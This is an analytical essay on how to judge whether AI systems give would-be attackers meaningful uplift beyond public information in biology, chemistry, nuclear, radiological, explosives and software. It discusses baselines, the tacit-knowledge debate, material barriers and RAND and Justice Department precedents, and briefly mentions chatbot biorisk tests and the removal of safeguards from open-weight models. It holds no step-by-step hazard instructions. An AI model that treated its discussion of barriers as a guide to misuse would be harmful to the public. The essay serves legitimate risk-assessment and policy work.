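# Public technical information and the risk of AI-assisted misuse: how the risk is judged in open and restricted fields

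## What AI adds to public information, and why the amount published matters

A hazard domain is a field whose knowledge could help someone cause mass harm. Biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and software security are the usual examples, and they differ widely in how much of their knowledge is public. Biologists publish most of their results in journals that anyone can read or buy, while governments keep much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons secret. General-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from published text and can search the web for more. Before a company releases such a system, someone has to judge whether it would give a malicious person meaningful help beyond public information. Public information is anything a person can lawfully find, buy or request without special permission.

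A common argument is that an AI system cannot add to the risk of misuse if everything it says is already on the internet. The United States' National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took this position in January 2024. It concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a biological weapon, because they gave no new information "beyond what is already available on the internet" (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2025). Google has since made a similar argument. When The New York Times asked it about worrying conversations with its model for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Google replied that its biologists had found the content of the model's answers to be publicly available and harmless.

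This argument is partly right, because what matters is the difference an AI system makes, and measuring that difference requires a comparison. In an early classroom exercise, small groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots about dangerous biology. The organisers concluded that such tools would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin and colleagues object that the exercise did not compare the chatbots' answers with what people could learn from the internet.

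Publicly available information is not always usable. A country's tax law is all public, and people still pay accountants. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledges that much or all of the relevant biological information is open to anyone with "above average search capabilities", which by definition excludes a large share of the population. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that the information is already online but conclude that AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster than searching alone would. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a web page cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process.

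Developers' rules allow for this distinction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model that only gathers public information within a field falls in the lowest tier. The second tier includes, for example, the kind of accurate, detailed help that a specialist would give in person and that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet.

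### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using the AI system. The starting point for measuring it is the baseline: what the same person could achieve with public sources and ordinary tools, but without the system under test. For a task that a person either completes or fails, the definition is a subtraction:

**uplift = (chance of success with AI and public sources) − (chance of success with public sources alone)**

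People can use search engines and libraries with or without a chatbot. If a study compared chatbot users with people who had no resources at all, its estimate of the AI's uplift would include everything a search engine provides. Uplift can also be zero or negative, since an assistant that confidently gives wrong answers may leave its user worse off than a textbook would.

Evaluators differ on what counts as an ordinary tool. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gave their comparison group internet access through a traditional search engine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make negligible or no use of AI as its baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into general use.

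The choice matters most once capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are in circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot take back such a release or watch how people use it, and that users can remove its safeguards. They add that running and modifying the very largest models takes so much computing power and skill that this risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. An open-weight model is therefore arguably one of the ordinary tools from the day of its release.

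In a hypothetical example, people complete a task 5% of the time with a search engine, 14% with an existing open-weight model and 15% with a new model. The new model's uplift is one percentage point over today's tools and ten points over those of 2021. A developer can use the smaller figure to judge how much this release changes, and a government can use the larger one to judge how much AI as a whole has raised the success rate. An evaluator who uses only the smaller figure could miss a large cumulative increase, because ten releases in a row could each add a point without any single comparison looking alarming.

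### Percentage points, ratios and the choice of user

To estimate how many more attempts would succeed with AI, readers need the increase in the success rate in percentage points. They learn very little from "AI doubled the success rate" unless they know the original rate. If 1,000 people attempted each task, doubling a success rate from 1% to 2% would produce 10 more successes, while raising one from 40% to 44%, a factor of only 1.1, would produce 40 more.

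Ratios are useful when the task under study is one stage of a longer process. Peppin and colleagues stress that information is usually an early stage, and that a malicious actor must still get equipment and materials, master laboratory work and carry out the plan. Reading does not remove these barriers. If an AI system raises the chance of producing a sound plan from 20% to 40%, and the chance of completing everything else is 1% either way (again, invented figures), the overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. That chance still doubles, but the gain is only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the plan alone. A large effect on a written plan can therefore have a small effect on the outcome, though Anthropic argues that in biology cheaper supplies and standardised kits have already lowered some of the material barriers.

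Evaluators also need a rule for when a difference is big enough to act on. Material uplift is uplift that passes a size and reliability threshold set before the study began. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant increase of at least a tenth of the scale's range, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. A doubling from 1% to 2% would fail that test, and so would a rise from 40% to 44%. Their scales recorded experts' ratings of written plans that nobody carried out, so even a ten-point rise would show only that experts judged the plans to be better or more likely to succeed.

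All of these numbers depend on whose chance of success is being estimated. A novice, meaning a person with little or no training in the hazard domain, may be unable to tell which of two conflicting sources is right, and gains a good deal from an assistant that can. A trained scientist already reads the literature and may mostly gain time, or a way into a neighbouring speciality. A state programme has staff, laboratories and often restricted information (information withheld by law, an institution or its owner). It would probably gain little from a good summary of public papers, but might gain a lot from faster research.

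Companies therefore set different thresholds for different users. OpenAI has one for novices creating known threats and a higher one for experts creating new ones. Anthropic set a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and later added another for "moderately resourced state programs". Definitions of "novice" also vary. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues wanted participants who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject, which would exclude some people in Anthropic's category.

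The least skilled attackers may not always gain the most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of them, but found no consistent pattern of low-skilled or high-skilled attackers benefiting more. These are modelled estimates, not counts of attacks. In biology, the virologist Gustavo Palacios told The New York Times that he was concerned about experienced people using AI, but doubted that an amateur could do the work at all.

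Palacios's doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that show a laboratory worker how a reaction is going and the parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues think that AI systems can now supply some of this knowledge. Experiments are needed to measure how much a lack of tacit knowledge limits novices, and the early ones were small. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants, Anthropic found no uplift from AI on basic laboratory tasks, but the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for even an excellent assistant to improve the results.

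### How publication changes uplift

Suppose a field begins to publish more. Three things happen, and they do not all push uplift the same way.

The AI system gets better at the subject, because it has more to learn from in training and more to find by search. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a language model called OLMo through six stages of its training and compared how often a fact appeared in the training text with how reliably the model could recall it. Frequency strongly predicted recall; the link appeared early in training and grew stronger. The reverse holds for rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey the ways in which models lose or distort knowledge that seldom appears in print, and *RPDR* (2026) notes that models tend to confuse obscure facts with better-known ones.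 (The experiments it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, so the weakness may be smaller in current models.)

*RPDR* addresses this by having the system fetch documents when a question comes in instead of relying on memory. This works only for documents the system can reach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection AI trained a model to answer hard questions by searching the web. The developers discarded questions that a model could answer without searching, since those answers probably appear often online and the model may have memorised them. They also discarded questions that depended on pages their search tool could not open or had never indexed. Some public information is thus in the model's memory, some can be found with its search tool, and some can be found only by a person with the patience to look for it.

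New textbooks, review articles and tutorials also help people who have no AI, and whatever those people can now do no longer counts as uplift from AI. If a field has a clear, reliable, free manual, people can get from it the help they would otherwise get from an AI assistant.

A hundred papers in different journals, using different terms and sometimes contradicting each other, contain more knowledge than one paper, but the reader has more to find, sort and interpret. An AI system can do much of that work. Gupta and colleagues describe the concern that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement that a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action".

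In the formula, publication raises the chance of success both with and without AI, so uplift grows only while the chance with AI rises faster. The table uses invented numbers to show how uplift could change for the same kind of person attempting comparable tasks in three fields.

| What the field publishes | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in percentage points | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
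|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Much, but scattered | 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Much, and well organised | 40% | 44% | 4 | 1.1 | 40 |

When a field publishes little, people can learn little about it without an AI model and only slightly more with one, because the model has learned little about the field and searching finds little more. When a field's knowledge is published but scattered, most people cannot assemble it unaided, and the model can do this well. The model adds less in a well-organised field because editors and teachers have already assembled the knowledge.

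In this example, uplift rises with openness and then falls, while the success rate with AI keeps rising, from 2% to 15% to 44%. The well-organised field is by far the most dangerous of the three, with or without AI, and its modest uplift means only that AI accounts for little of the danger. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the uplift column, but deciding how well to guard the field's laboratories also requires the success rates.

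The example suggests the hypothesis that uplift is greatest where knowledge is public but scattered. The example's numbers are invented, so they are not evidence for the hypothesis, which could be wrong in at least two ways. First, a model that reasons well from general science would depend less on what specialists publish, and could give substantial uplift even in a field that publishes little. Second, a model that can carry out tasks as well as explain them might add a great deal even in a field with good public manuals. Software is the obvious field to check for this, because an AI system can do the work itself.

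Comparing fields will not easily show how much the amount published matters, because fields differ in other ways too. OpenAI notes that the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. If a study found low uplift for nuclear weapons, secrecy or the material barriers could explain it, and the result alone would not show which. A cleaner test would stay within one field and change only what the model can learn or look up.

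## First step: establish what a field publishes and what else stands in the way

Before testing an AI system, an assessor needs to know what would still stop a person who already had all the relevant information. A model that answered every question correctly would make little difference if the person still lacked a closely guarded material, but even a small gain in knowledge could matter a great deal if hardly anything else stood in the way. The assessor should therefore begin by writing a description of the hazard domain, and finish it before seeing any test results so that the results cannot influence it.

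The first step is to record how much of the field's knowledge is public, who restricts the rest, and which barriers have nothing to do with information. A single answer for a whole field is often misleading, because a field can publish its basic science and keep its engineering secret. Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide a weapons project into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They spent a year consulting specialists through interviews, a survey and a workshop, and concluded that AI helps most with work people can do on a computer, which comes mostly at the start. Their conclusions are informed opinion rather than measurement, and they favoured specialists who advise governments.

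The description also has to specify a user. A locked laboratory stops a novice but not someone who works there, and a government may own material that a small group could never get.

A description of what a field publishes needs a date, because fields can become more or less open. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, February 2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on certain infectious-disease data. If governments adopt those controls, biology will become slightly less open. Increases in openness are harder to undo, since nobody can recall data once it has spread across the open web.

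The table broadly describes six domains. Bajema and Zarka cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the rows for radiological hazards and explosives are based on the general pattern of licensing and regulation.

| Hazard domain | How open the knowledge is | Who restricts it | Barriers that are not informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly open | Institutions and funders, for some risky work; governments, for past weapons programmes | Practical skill; controlled access to dangerous organisms; suitable laboratories |
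| Chemistry | Mostly open, except for weapons work and trade secrets | Governments and companies | Controls on chemicals; inspection of plants; danger to the maker; practical skill |
| Radiological hazards | Radiation science and safety are open; security arrangements are not | Regulators and licence holders | Licensed and guarded sources; danger to the handler; radiation detectors |
| Nuclear weapons | Basic physics is open; weapon design is secret | Governments | Guarded fissile material; very large plants; money; experienced teams |
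| Explosives | General chemistry and industrial safety are open; much military work is not | Governments and manufacturers | Licensing; limits on sales of some ingredients; danger to the maker |
| Software | Very open, though many companies keep their code private | Companies; researchers and governments that hold back newly found flaws | Few: mainly the target's defences, and the cost of computing |

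### Why the fields differ

Biology grew through open publication. Researchers in medicine and agriculture build on each other's results, and many now post papers online before peer review. The field's equipment is also widely used in commerce. Bajema and Zarka contrast this with the nuclear sector, which has fewer commercial uses, tighter regulation and a slower pace of change.

Most controls in biology apply to particular organisms and the laboratories that hold them. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, scientists must complete specialised training and accept continuing medical surveillance before they can work with the most dangerous pathogens and begin to learn the practical skills involved. Some institutions and funders also review risky experiments in advance, but biologists can publish most work without permission.

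Chemists publish about as freely as biologists, but governments watch the products of chemistry much more closely. They do this mainly through the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 and administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty bans chemical weapons and takes on the harder task of regulating toxic chemicals that industry uses for ordinary purposes. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, each with its own rules on production, declaration, inspection and transfer. The strictest rules apply to chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while the loosest schedule covers chemicals that industry produces in large amounts.

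Member states report to the OPCW on their relevant chemicals and plants when they join and every year afterwards, according to a guide published by the World Trade Organization. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, adds that states must also declare any chemical weapons or related facilities they have had since 1946, and that the treaty sets threshold amounts for declaring particular types of chemicals. Inspectors then visit sites to check the declarations. Guidance for companies from DESNZ, the UK's energy department, says that most but not all declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection, and that the visits are meant to deter violations as well as build confidence. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection.

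Very few of the Convention's controls apply to knowledge. Members promise never to help anyone make chemical weapons, which would cover deliberate instruction, but they also agree to exchange scientific and technical information for peaceful purposes. The Convention does not require people to declare what chemistry they have read, and its inspectors do not check what universities teach. If an AI system made chemistry easier to understand, the controls on chemicals and chemical plants would still work as before, but they would not limit what people learned from the system.

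Governments also control radiological hazards and explosives by restricting access to materials, and they leave most of the underlying science alone. Hospitals and factories need staff who understand radiation, so the science and the safety rules are openly taught. Regulators license radioactive sources and require their owners to secure them. These sources have many more lawful users than fissile material does, so they are easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear weapon. For explosives, the European Union limits the sale of certain ingredients to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.

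Nuclear weapons are the main case in which governments guard both the knowledge and the material. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes weapon design secret. Even without that secrecy, a new programme would need many other things. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis lists some of what a state would need, almost none of it information: fissile material, several kinds of scientist, computing power, processing plants, money, test sites, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Bajema and Zarka likewise conclude that AI could make parts of a nuclear programme more efficient but would not significantly reduce its overall cost and risk.

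Because of this double protection, the absence of successful attackers says little about how well the secrets have held.

Programmers publish a great deal of code, and researchers who find a security flaw commonly tell the software's maker before they tell the public. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that builds tests of AI systems, contrasts software with biology in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. In software, a model can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and act directly in digital systems, without the physical work that biology requires. An assessor who applied the description of biology to software would assume barriers that do not exist there.

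### Whether published knowledge is enough

Scholars disagree about how far published knowledge would take someone in fields where material is not the main obstacle. The dispute is mainly about tacit knowledge, a term with a wide and a narrow sense. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that covers knowledge nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. The difference matters for AI because a model might supply a skill that experts could write down but haven't, while a model trained on text would have much more trouble with a skill that nobody can describe.

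In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear programmes and the recollections of weapon designers to argue that some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons exists only in people. If designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. Ritchie (2023) later applied this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of such knowledge as one of the changes that make disarmament hard to reverse.

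One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's examples is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicists had expected the hard part to be producing the fissile material, not designing the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

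Theoretical physics alone was not enough for the staff at Los Alamos to build a bomb. They had no earlier programme's documents to follow, so we cannot judge from their work whether good documents would have been enough. The history of biological weapons provides a better test, because it includes a programme that received full instructions and still struggled.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, describes a case in which written instructions were not enough. A Soviet institute in Russia designed two weapons and sent them to other facilities for production, with extensive protocols and samples. Staff there could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help in person. At one site, Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, success took five years. Scientists from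 Russia had to work alongside the local staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the site took a further three years of experiments, and the result still differed from the original.

These were trained people with state support, detailed documents and physical samples, so the case is good evidence that documents can fall short. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the shortfall in terms of tacit knowledge, which individuals, teams and organisations hold in different forms. Individuals build up skills over years, sometimes without noticing. Teams develop shared knowledge that no single member has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. A covert programme usually starts with little of this knowledge, and secrecy makes learning harder.

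She thinks analysts have missed this because they borrowed their assumptions from nuclear weapons. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of her research, the main nuclear challenge is acquiring scarce materials, whereas the larger barrier in biology is acquiring the necessary knowledge. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that people see biological technology on open sale and wrongly conclude that the weapons must be easy to make. Her own view came from an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. Kathleen Vogel, who studies intelligence and security policy, similarly criticised American assessments of biological threats in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) for concentrating on technology and paying too little attention to the people and organisations that have to make it work.

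The argument about tacit knowledge also applies to AI. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, a chatbot's instructions are still only written information. An untrained user cannot tell which instructions are wrong, and even correct ones do not give the user the skill to carry them out. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, agrees that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and not by reading.

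#### The reply from SecureBio

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay for SecureBio, object that this argument lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real obstacle for novices. But they say that people learn ordinary laboratory technique much faster, and they rank skills by how long each takes to learn:

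- basic manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without
- carrying out a whole procedure in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months
- adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years
- diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years

These figures are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not experimental results. In support, Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. They also argue that the simplest forms of misuse would need only foundational skills, so people's inexperience would give society very little protection.

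The numbers show that basic competence is common. They are weaker evidence about a person learning alone and in secret, since most of those graduates and students had teachers, equipment and a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory. They may matter more for assessing someone with a biology degree, who already has the basic technique and may lack only specialist judgement. An AI system that supplied some of that judgement could help this person more than a complete novice. The essay leaves the effect of AI to a later instalment.

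SecureBio's other writing does discuss AI. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a 2026 post on leaving his job as director of the organisation's AI group, Donoughe says that how much expertise is truly tacit remains an open empirical question. But in his group's studies so far, scientists have overestimated how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form others can read, and he concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also expects AI to substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, in a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, go further and reject the assumption that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

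Revill and Jefferson take a position in between. They think security debates have often neglected tacit knowledge and understood it poorly, but that advances in information and communications technology have partly eroded it. That seems right, if incomplete. A person who could once learn a technique only by visiting a laboratory can now watch a recording or ask a specialist online, and neither requires AI.

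#### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. The Soviet facilities were trying to reproduce ambitious weapons at an industrial site, while SecureBio's scientists have in mind the least demanding project that could still do serious harm. Five years of difficulty with the first does not prove that the second would be difficult. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that assessments often stop at the early stages, where a small group looks most capable, and leave out later stages that each require separate skills. An assessor has to say which outcome the description covers before using evidence from either side.

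The historical cases are also limited evidence about skill. There are few of them, governments kept most of the details secret, and the programmes struggled with management and concealment as well as know-how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley plausibly treats these problems as connected, which means we cannot infer from the cases how a well-run group would fare with the same documents. The cases all predate AI assistants that can answer questions while a person works.

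Observing people directly in laboratories would provide better evidence, and both sides want it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks for studies of what scientists can actually do with AI. Donoughe calls for controlled uplift studies, though he warns that they will overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), by a scholar at the University of Virginia, explains that written tests are a poor substitute because much of the work consists of small decisions that never appear in a published method. Some developers have already acted without such studies. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

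Until there is better evidence, an assessor can reasonably record skill as a barrier in biology, but should give it less weight than the need for a guarded material. A person can study biology lawfully for years without arousing suspicion and keep the skills they learn, while guards and licences can keep out experts as well as novices.

### When material is the main barrier

A short calculation shows how much a material barrier limits the effect of knowledge. Let *m* be the chance that a person obtains the necessary material. Let *k*₀ be the chance that someone who has it completes everything else without AI, and *k*₁ the same chance with AI. If AI does not affect the chance of getting the material, then:

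**uplift = m × (k₁ − k₀)**

The part in brackets cannot exceed 1, so uplift cannot exceed *m*. If one attempt in 10,000 would obtain the material, even an AI system that turned certain failure into certain success at every other step would add only one success per 10,000 attempts. Publishing all the field's secrets would have the same limit, because nobody could use them without the material.

Where material is the main barrier, neither open publication nor AI changes the risk much by spreading knowledge alone. This conclusion is strongest for small groups seeking a nuclear weapon. It is weaker for chemical and radiological hazards, where more people have lawful access to the relevant materials, and weaker still for biology. It doesn't apply to software, where there is almost no material to guard.

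The conclusion would fail if AI helped people get the material, since *m* would then rise too. Bajema and Zarka's specialists thought AI might help somewhat with acquisition, in nuclear projects as well as chemical and biological ones. An assessor who assumes *m* is fixed therefore has to justify that separately. A test of scientific knowledge is not enough, because it does not measure the strength of guards, licensing systems or export controls.

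It would also fail for anyone who already has the material. For a state with its own supply, *m* is close to 1 and the full gain in brackets counts, so a reassuring result for a terrorist group should not be applied to a government. Bajema and Zarka expect well-resourced states to benefit most from AI in any case, particularly if they can train models on their own classified data.

New technology could lower the barrier itself. Bajema and Zarka suggest watching 3D printing, gene synthesis and robotics, because these turn digital designs into physical things. Robots could also weaken the skill barrier. Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller reports that in one SecureBio test, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following a procedure written by an AI system. The test covered only one step under controlled conditions, far short of a complete project, but a person would have needed training to do that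 step by hand.

Finally, the ceiling applies to each attempt and doesn't account for how many people try or how much damage a success would do. Bajema and Zarka note that few non-state groups have moved from interest to action in biology, although information has become easier to get over the past three decades. If AI led many more people to try, total risk could grow even if each attempt's chance of success barely changed. One extra success in 10,000 attempts would be trivial for most crimes, but not for a nuclear explosion in a city.

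## Second step: ask whether published information is useful, unique and worth withholding

After describing a field, an assessor can ask whether withholding any of its published information would make misuse harder. Governments had to answer this question well before chatbots existed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies removed maps and other records from their websites, under time pressure and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and satellite images to the US military, then asked RAND how much such material could help an attacker.

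In reply, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *Mapping the Risks*, proposed a procedure for geospatial information, meaning anything that describes where places are and what is there. It consists of three questions, which they called filters:

- Usefulness: would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
- Uniqueness: could an attacker readily get the same information from another source, or by going to look?
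- Benefits and costs: would the gain in security from restricting the information exceed the loss to everyone who uses it lawfully?

An official asks the questions about each dataset in that order. A dataset that would not help an attacker can stay public, and one that an attacker could easily replace usually can too. The official weighs the benefits and drawbacks of withholding a dataset, which is the most difficult part, only if it is both useful to an attacker and hard to replace.

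### What RAND found

RAND's data specialists searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found that 465 programmes, offices and initiatives across 30 agencies and departments published geospatial information. From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. They also searched more than 2,000 other websites and sampled over 300 non-federal sources, including companies, universities, local governments, campaign groups and hobbyists.

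A separate group of targeting specialists had worked out what kinds of information attackers need, and the two groups then rated each dataset together. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a short summary for policymakers, reports that fewer than 6% of the datasets were potentially useful to an attacker and fewer than 1% were both useful and unique. The full study gives the counts behind these percentages.

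| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 629 | 100% |
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The largest drop came when the data specialists, who had flagged 493 datasets on their own, consulted the targeting specialists and together they judged only 36 useful. Reviewers who know a subject but not what an attacker would need from it can easily restrict far too much.

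The uniqueness filter then removed 32 of the remaining 36 datasets because attackers could get the same or better information elsewhere. The four left, the most sensitive group, came from three federal sources. Agencies had already withdrawn all four or put them behind passwords, so RAND could not examine two of them and had to judge their sensitivity without reading the data.

Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the 629 datasets since the attacks. These included the four sensitive ones, but the other 35 rated below medium once RAND took other sources into account. By this measure, about nine in ten withdrawals were unnecessary. RAND acknowledged that the withdrawals may have been prudent at the time and recommended that agencies review them.

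These figures depend on RAND's threshold for usefulness. It rated a further 205 datasets as having a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge. Counting those as useful would raise the total from 36 to 241, or 38% of the sample. The ratings were expert judgements, although the team chose the higher rating when in doubt. Because RAND picked the datasets that looked most worrying, the percentages do not describe federal data as a whole. RAND concluded that sensitive public information of this kind may be scarce, but it could not rule out that some of it would help an attacker.

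The finding that no dataset was critical offers limited reassurance, because RAND called a dataset critical only if an attacker could not go ahead without it. RAND also found that attackers can switch to other sources or change their plans to suit what they know, so hardly any single dataset could have met this definition. An AI system would probably not count as critical either, since a determined person can nearly always find another way to learn. Uplift is a better measure because it also counts help that a person could have managed without.

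#### The filter RAND could not put numbers on

RAND did not weigh benefits against costs for any large number of datasets. Its sponsor had asked it to evaluate both, but a literature review found very little research on what public access to this information is worth. The nearest evidence concerned mapping software. In 62 federal case studies from the early 1990s, the savings were 1.2 to 5.6 times the cost. Mapping systems can therefore pay for themselves, but the savings figures don't measure what the public would lose if an agency closed one.

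RAND instead gave officials a list of eight kinds of benefit to consider, including public safety, emergency planning, scientific research and the right of residents to know about local hazards. For instance, a fishing crew needs accurate charts, and a fire service needs to know what is on a site before its crews arrive. Officials must still use their judgement to make the final decision, but they are less likely to overlook the users who would lose access if they have to name them.

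Later guidance kept this procedure. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) cite the RAND study and start from its finding that little public geospatial information is sensitive. They give agencies and other data holders a standard decision tree for reviewing their data. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, still offers that decision tree as a model.

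### Instructions that were already everywhere

Two earlier government assessments had dealt with similar questions and reached different policies. The first concerned instructions for making bombs. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Senate voted to make it a crime to teach or distribute such instructions if the person intended or knew that someone would use them for a crime. Negotiators from the two houses of Congress dropped the ban in 1996 and asked the Attorney General for a study instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), Congress wanted to know:

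- how much instructional material the public could get
- whether terrorists had used it, and whether they were likely to in future
- how far existing law already covered it, and whether new law was needed
- how far the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protected it

The Justice Department answered in April 1997 that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions. Circumstantial evidence suggested that defendants in a number of crimes had relied on them, and law enforcement agencies expected this to continue. Such evidence can show that an offender had the instructions, but not whether the offender would have failed without them. The department also found that existing laws on conspiracy and aiding a crime left gaps.

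Most of the difficulty was constitutional. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) explained that the First Amendment generally protects a person who publishes lawfully obtained facts, even when misuse by some reader is foreseeable. It gives much less protection to someone who passes on the same facts to help with a crime, because the teaching is then part of the crime, as when an adviser shows a client how to cheat on a tax return. The department's lawyers thought the government could also punish a person who published instructions to the world with a criminal purpose, but warned that the purpose might be very hard to prove.

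Congress passed a revised ban in 1999, now section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. It covers information about explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to teach or distribute this information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A publisher who knows only that some unknown reader might do harm commits neither offence. The same is probably true of a company whose AI model answers a stranger's question, although the 1997 and 2003 analyses predate such systems and include no court decision on that point.

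By RAND's later filters, this information was useful to an attacker but far from unique, and withholding it would have raised serious constitutional problems, so the filters would have supported leaving it public. Although the Justice Department found the instructions widely available, it also found them likely to contribute to future crimes and supported a law against using them to help criminals.

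The same distinction applies when a developer argues that its model is safe because all of its output is already online. The uniqueness filter estimates how much security a government would gain by removing one source, not how dangerous the information is or how much more dangerous it becomes when someone explains it well.

### Information that was public but not assembled

The Justice Department's second assessment was about a database the government had created. After the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required US plants that handle large amounts of very hazardous chemicals to plan for accidents. About 15,000 plants sent plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including estimates of the harm an accident could do beyond the site. When the EPA considered putting the plans online, the FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone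 in the world could then search them anonymously for a target.

In 1999 Congress suspended public access to the estimates for at least a year and asked for two studies, which the President assigned to separate agencies. The Justice Department had to assess how much posting the estimates on the internet would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and the EPA how far public disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. Together, the studies in effect covered both sides of what RAND would later call the benefits and costs filter.

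The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that posting the estimates would increase the risk by giving attackers "one-stop shopping" across thousands of plants. Its main concern was anonymity, because people can read a document online without leaving the trace they would leave by asking an official for it.

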